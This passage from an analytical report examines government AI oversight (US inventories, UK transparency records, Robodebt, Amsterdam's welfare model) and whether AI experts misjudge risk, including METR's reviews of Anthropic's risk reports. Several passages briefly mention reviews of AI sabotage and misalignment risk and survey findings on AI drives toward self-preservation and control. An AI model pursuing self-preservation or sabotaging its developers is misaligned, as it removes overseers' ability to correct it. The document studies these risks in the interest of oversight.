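Energy's reclassification is also hard to judge. The two uses were general office assistants from Microsoft, which are unlikely to be the principal basis for many important decisions, so the new label may be correct. But the definition gives agencies wide discretion. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement labeled uses "not high-impact" when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labeled uses high-impact even though the output was not the sole basis.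 Of the uses that Brookings could trace from 2024 to 2025, 32 lost their high-risk status and 8 gained it. The number of compliant systems an agency reports therefore depends partly on how it decides which systems have to comply.

Agency size probably affects compliance as well. In 2025, the 13 large agencies in Brookings' data reported an average of 211 AI uses, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and 5 at small ones. Large agencies probably have more engineers, so size is a likely confounder, as it is among companies. Brookings did not compare compliance by size or by technical staff.

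### Skills shortages and unfilled posts

The US government advertises for few AI specialists. Brookings found more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI skills. The number that mentioned them rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, then fell when the second Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted only 160 advertisements for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

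Contractors do much of the work instead, and helped build 72% of the fully operational AI systems for which agencies gave details. Agencies still need people who can tell whether a contractor's product works, and some struggle to find them. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials described difficulty getting data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. This is the clearest way a lack of expertise could weaken governance in a public body, because an official who can't judge a contractor's test results may have to trust the contractor.

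Posts can also go unfilled for reasons other than a lack of candidates. The Defense Department's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help make the department's AI trustworthy, had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was being restructured. A council set up to resolve problems with responsible AI also did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, which GAO linked to competing work.

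The department's AI chief lost some standing in the same period. Until August 2025, this official reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The position now comes under the head of research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the military's use of AI. In January 2026, the department adopted a strategy that put speed first. Low priority and weak authority seem to explain the empty posts at least as well as a shortage of talent does.

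GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output, and three didn't know whether they would. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. GAO cautioned that such a small sample can't represent the whole department. GAO also couldn't easily have tested whether the better-staffed offices did better, because its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

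British data on skills are better. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for a report published in March 2024. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee used the survey and later government figures to describe the problem:

- 70% of the bodies surveyed called recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills a barrier to using AI.
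- About half of the posts in the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled.
- Technical architects, who design computer systems, earned 35% less in the public sector than in the private sector, a gap of about £30,000 a year.
- Digital and data staff made up 5.4% of the civil service, compared with 8% to 12% in private industry.

The question about skills concerned whether bodies could use AI, not whether they could control it. Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the committee similarly blamed patchy expertise for the uneven adoption of AI. If a lack of expertise limits adoption, hiring experts could increase a department's exposure, as it can at companies.

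### What happened when disclosure became mandatory

The number of records that British public bodies published under the ATRS rose quickly after the government made them mandatory.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

There is no sign of a comparable increase in skill. In May 2026, digital staff still made up only about 5% of the civil service, and the technology department described to the committee a plan to reach 10% by 2030 (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). So the duty, and pressure from Parliament to carry it out, explain the rise better than new experts do.

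The duty alone was slow to work. The committee complained in March 2025 that too few departments were reporting, and doubted that the technology department had enough leverage over the others. The government then promised to publish records for all relevant tools ministries had identified by March 2025. It did so by the end of 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. A deadline with a defined list of tools seems to have worked better than a general instruction. But the promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to ministries, and outsiders can't check whether ministries identified all their tools.

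Dutch audit findings are consistent with this. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 organizations and found 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. In a 2022 audit of nine government algorithms, the court found that only three met all its basic requirements. The Netherlands and Britain differ in many other ways, so comparing their registers can't isolate the effect of a legal duty.

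Publishing a record is also much easier than running a safe system. Someone with modest technical knowledge can describe a fraud model's purpose and data, but may not notice that the model works badly for people with irregular incomes. The rise in ATRS records therefore shows that a publication requirement can improve disclosure without much new expertise, but it does not show whether the requirement improves testing.

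Australian agencies must publish statements about how they use AI, but many fail to do so properly, according to research reported by Region (2026). The Australian government also scrapped a promised AI advisory body.

### Robodebt and Amsterdam's fraud model

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple automated calculations, with no machine learning. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

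Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would therefore count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight without work and could produce a debt, even though the person had reported everything honestly. People who disputed a debt had to find old payslips to prove their case.

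In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law. In 2018, an outside law firm reached the same conclusion as the government's lawyers in draft advice, but the department never had the advice finalized. A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

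A statistician could have shown how often averaging gave the wrong answer, which might have added to the pressure to stop. But senior officials already had advice that the method was unlawful, and front-line staff had also complained. The main things missing were a willingness to act on bad news and someone with the authority to stop the scheme. More technical staff would probably have made little difference under the same leaders.

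Amsterdam was much more careful with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for possible fraud or error. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and tested the model for bias.

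The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the training data, which reduced that bias, and the city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than human caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project that November.

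Technical skill mattered in Amsterdam. Without people who could measure error rates for different groups, the city might have put a biased model into permanent use. But skill could not make the model both fair and useful, and the tests prevented harm only because the city had already decided to run a trial and its leaders were willing to abandon the project. A council that included welfare recipients had also objected to the model, so the test results were not the only argument against it.

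The two cases differ too much to be a controlled comparison. Amsterdam was testing a new tool in one city, after scandals elsewhere had made officials wary, while Australia's government expected large savings from a national scheme. Still, they suggest that experts are needed to find faults and people with authority are needed to act on them. Amsterdam needed experts to discover the fault in its tool, while Australia's decision-makers carried on after lawyers had pointed out the scheme's fault.

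### Whether technically able staff bypassed controls

The Trump administration created the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025, partly to modernize government technology, and DOGE teams were placed inside agencies. This might seem to be a case of technically skilled staff disregarding an agency's rules. GAO spent 18 months examining whether six of the teams had followed data security controls, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026).

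GAO found that the DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but couldn't determine the extent of that access. The other two agencies didn't answer its requests for this information. Some DOGE staff had completed privacy or security training. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the teams followed or bypassed controls.

The audit is better evidence that even an auditor with excellent technical staff can't do much if an agency refuses to provide records. GAO has a legal right to the information it requested, but one agency's lawyer disputed this, and others cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. According to Brookings, the federal AI inventories also leave out AI that DOGE used.

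### Hiring experts or strengthening duties

The case for hiring experts is strongest where an agency already wants to test its AI but can't do it well. The independent reviewers that M-25-21 requires, for example, need enough technical skill to challenge a test. As agencies buy more of their systems from vendors, they will need more people who can question the vendors' claims.

Experts would help an agency less if it ignores its own staff or leaves oversight posts empty. Such an agency should first give someone the power to stop a system and have outsiders check whether that person uses that power. Britain's experience also suggests a firm deadline can improve disclosure faster than recruitment can. Several of the government's promised reforms, including work to bring digital expertise onto departments' boards, have been delayed until late 2026, according to another *Letter from the Permanent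 Secretary* (2026).

Both remedies require money, whether to offer data scientists competitive salaries or to give staff enough time to fulfil a legal duty to monitor 90 systems. On present evidence, stronger duties and oversight look like the better way to get agencies to report their systems and begin testing them, while expertise probably matters more for the quality of the tests. The evidence that expertise improves testing comes mainly from Amsterdam and from officials' accounts of their difficulties, since the audits rarely measure how good an agency's tests are.

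A good comparison would look at agencies that have the same duties but different amounts of expertise. The US job cuts of 2025 may provide one. Many AI specialists had joined the government only recently and were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. Some agencies therefore probably lost a larger share of their AI staff than others for reasons unrelated to how well they governed AI. Researchers could compare what happened next, as in this invented example:

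| Agencies | High-impact systems with sound tests before the cuts | After the cuts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost many AI specialists | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Lost few AI specialists | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

effect of losing more specialists = −20 − (−5) = −15 percentage points

The second group shows what would probably have happened anyway, for example because the rules changed under the new administration. The estimate would be wrong if the agencies that lost AI specialists also lost more lawyers, privacy officers or money for oversight, so researchers would need to record those losses too. Auditors would also have to retest a sample of systems themselves instead of counting completed forms. It may be too late to reconstruct good data from before the cuts.

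A comparison of agencies at one point in time would be easier but less informative. With the 41 agencies in Brookings' data, researchers would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between expertise and compliance only if it were about 0.43 or stronger. Excluding agencies with no high-impact AI would shrink the sample further. Adding state and city governments would help if researchers compared bodies with similar legal duties.

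Britain's phased introduction of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) could test whether requiring public bodies to publish records makes their AI systems safer. If some bodies had to publish earlier than similar bodies with similar staff, researchers could compare the two groups during the gap to see whether the first group also tested more of its systems and withdrew more of the faulty ones. If it only published more records, the duty would have improved transparency without making the systems safer.

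## Whether AI experts judge their own risks well

Good tests and the authority to act on them are of limited use if the people who interpret the results are too sure of themselves. Overconfidence in this sense is a gap between confidence and accuracy:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of judgments that turn out to be correct

Suppose a team of AI engineers reviews 100 releases and is 90% sure each time that the release has no serious fault. If the team is well calibrated, about 90 of the releases will turn out to be sound. If only 70 do, the team is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The company in the earlier example delays a release only if the chance of a serious failure is above 25%. This team would tell the company that the chance was 10%, so the company would go ahead, although the true chance was 30%.

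People who call AI experts overconfident may mean that experts overrate their own skill, that they underrate risks outside their specialty, or that their organizations overrate their own controls. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, an engineer who accurately judges their own skill at training models may have no idea how a criminal would misuse one.

### Whether people who know AI overrate their own performance

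*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues the most direct so far. In their first study, 246 people used an AI chatbot to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Participants who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately.

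The weakest performers on a test usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. When people used AI, the pattern weakened or disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests this is because people normally judge their skill by the quality of what they produce, and a novice with a chatbot can produce work that looks like an expert's. If so, engineers who use AI to write their safety tests could also misjudge their own skill, because the tests would look thorough whether or not the engineers could have noticed what was missing.

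Fernandes and colleagues' study used logic puzzles, which are very different from AI risk, and its participants were not professional AI developers. Studies of this kind also tend to measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves, so a generally confident person will both report more knowledge and estimate a higher score for themselves. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how carefully they used a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did. The participants who judged themselves least accurately in Fernandes and colleagues' study may therefore only have believed that they knew a lot about AI.

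Luck can also distort measures of overconfidence. Suppose two people of equal ability both expect to get 14 questions right, and one gets 16 while the other gets 12. Subtracting each score from the estimate makes the first look too modest and the second look overconfident. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which examines overconfidence among Canadian adults, avoids this subtraction for that reason. But good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across a group, so luck can't explain why Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated by 4 points on average.

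A 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to the work of AI companies. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. AI tools have improved a lot since then and probably save programmers time now. The programmers' error is still informative because they were judging their own speed at their own job.

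### What AI researchers know about safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether AI researchers who know little about safety research are less worried about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk.

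| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field's abstract overstates how unfamiliar experts were with instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but 21% was the share who knew it well or fairly well.

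Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of the others. An engineer who believes that AIs can always be turned off has less reason to insist on tests before a release, so this difference could matter for governance.

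This does not prove that AI experts have a blind spot. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may also come from a handful of people. Field's percentages imply that about eight respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a single fellowship. They knew the safety terms best and disagreed most strongly that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its safety.

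People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About four in ten respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", although it comes close to describing what most of them do at work. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the name of the theory that predicts this.

Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. If ignorance were the main reason for a lack of concern, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect, though people can't learn much about a field from one short passage.

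The survey's main limitation is that it can't show whether the less worried experts underrate the risk, since that would require knowing how large the risk is. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey better supports the more modest conclusion that people skilled in building AI often know little about AI safety research. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some ordinary machine-learning methods, though this gap was smaller.

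### Whether organizations overrate their controls

In 2021, BCG asked executives at more than 1,000 large organizations how far their responsible AI programs had progressed. It also asked about specific practices, scored each program from the answers, and concluded that 55% of respondents had overestimated their program's maturity. That percentage depends on where BCG drew the line between stages. An executive who called a program "fully implemented" may have meant something less demanding than BCG did. The 55% figure also does not show that organizations with more AI experts overestimated by more, as the argument about experts requires.

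No newer survey appears to have repeated the comparison. Respondents to more recent surveys, including Carbone's and McKinsey's, have been fairly critical of their own organizations, so they don't seem generally complacent. Even critical managers can still overrate their programs, though.

Failures of particular controls are stronger evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap at the time and later revised its view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. One of the most technically able companies in the world therefore had less protection than it thought. But the public knows about the gap only because Anthropic found and disclosed it, and less expert companies may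 have similar gaps that nobody has found.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's assessments of its own risks, so this case is unusually well documented. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) supported the company's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR (May 2026) also agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." It had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

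In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

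The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

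METR's own estimate is too uncertain to prove Anthropic wrong. Most of the team thought that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR also had two more months of data than Anthropic had in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily judge for themselves.

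Anthropic does not dispute much of this. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He admitted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

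The private version of the August report is the most interesting part of the case because, if Anthropic's staff already thought a factor above two was plausible, their judgment was reasonably close to METR's and any understatement was in what the company told the public. Such an understatement might reflect commercial motives or caution, neither of which is overconfidence.

Outsiders were no better at predicting the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

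Anthropic's staff also gave an estimate that looks far too high. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the overall acceleration at about two. But the two numbers measure different things, and Cotra shows how both could be roughly right. Better models come from new ideas and from more computing power. If only the ideas speed up, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding ideas in turn takes both labor and experiments, and experiments need computing power too. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor:

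speed-up in labor needed = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. The calculation is rough, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 doesn't show that the staff were fooling themselves.

One case could not establish a bias, because a company whose estimates were right on average would still underestimate the speed-up about half the time.

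### Knowing more and trusting less

Some evidence suggests that people who understand AI are more wary of it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found, using data from several countries and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. People in four surveys expected the opposite. Those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, which made it more appealing, even though they did not think it was more capable or more ethical.

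The pattern may not hold for every kind of AI. A later reanalysis of one of the six studies reproduced the overall result but found no significant link for text tools such as chatbots. The participants were also consumers, and being slow to adopt a product doesn't mean judging its dangers correctly, since a person who avoids AI altogether may be overestimating the risk.

These results can be reconciled with Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. Someone who knows how language models work may distrust them in general but overestimate their own ability to catch the models' mistakes. That combination would be dangerous in a company, because its experts would warn everyone else about AI while making exceptions for their own systems.

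### Financial experts on bank boards

Banking offers a comparison in which the results of taking risks are already known. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studied US banks before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. An earlier draft (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) found that the link between financial expertise and poor performance in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

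In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) similarly found that more financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. They suggest that overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards were responsible for this pattern.

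Neither study measured what directors believed, so overconfidence is only one explanation. Minton and colleagues' results would look the same if expert directors had fully understood the risks and taken them because shareholders stood to gain. Banks may also have recruited financial experts because they already planned to expand into complicated products. Similarly, banks with more AI staff may have had higher losses because their businesses were more complicated.

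The comparison with banks applies best to AI companies where technical experts sit on the board or run the company, since most engineers have no vote on strategy. How well it applies also depends on the kind of expert. A bank director with a career in investment banking is an expert in making money from risk, and the nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably someone who builds products rather than someone who studies how models fail. Still, the bank studies show that expert oversight isn't necessarily cautious.

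### Testing experts' judgment

The simplest test is to have experts record forecasts and check them later. Before each release, the engineers, the risk staff and an outside reviewer could separately estimate the chance that hired testers will get past the model's safeguards within 40 hours. Someone who made no forecast would then judge the result. The forecasts should be about the final version of the model, because a team that predicts a fault and then fixes it would otherwise seem to have been wrong.

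A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the judgment was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. The table compares five invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team from the start of this section | 90% | 70% | 0.25 |
| The same team with accurate confidence | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
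| A better but still overconfident team | 90% | 80% | 0.17 |
| A cautious manager | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The original team scores no better than a coin toss because its 30 confident mistakes lower its score so much. But the better team easily outscores the cautious manager, even though only the manager is perfectly calibrated. A company that replaced its overconfident experts with modest people who knew less could end up with worse judgments.

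Roughly 30 forecasts would be enough to distinguish a team that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. But if a team puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per release and the true chance is 1 in 100, dozens of releases will probably pass before anyone has reason to doubt the team. Companies would therefore have to rely on forecasts of warning signs, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic already makes such forecasts and gave METR some for a future model. It could publish them once they are no longer sensitive.

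Outside reviews could show whether a company tends to overestimate or underestimate its risks. The reviewers would need to make their own estimates before reading the company's, to avoid being influenced by them. If the company had no bias, reviewers should find its estimates too high about as often as too low. It would take six disagreements in a row in the same direction to be reasonably sure of a bias, since the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

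Reviewers also need access to the evidence and freedom to publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a company with a veto could allow only favorable reviews to be published, which would hide the bias the reviews were meant to find.

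Either test would also have to include people with less technical expertise. If engineers were overconfident by 10 points and the managers who overrule them by 30, the company would still be safer listening to the engineers.
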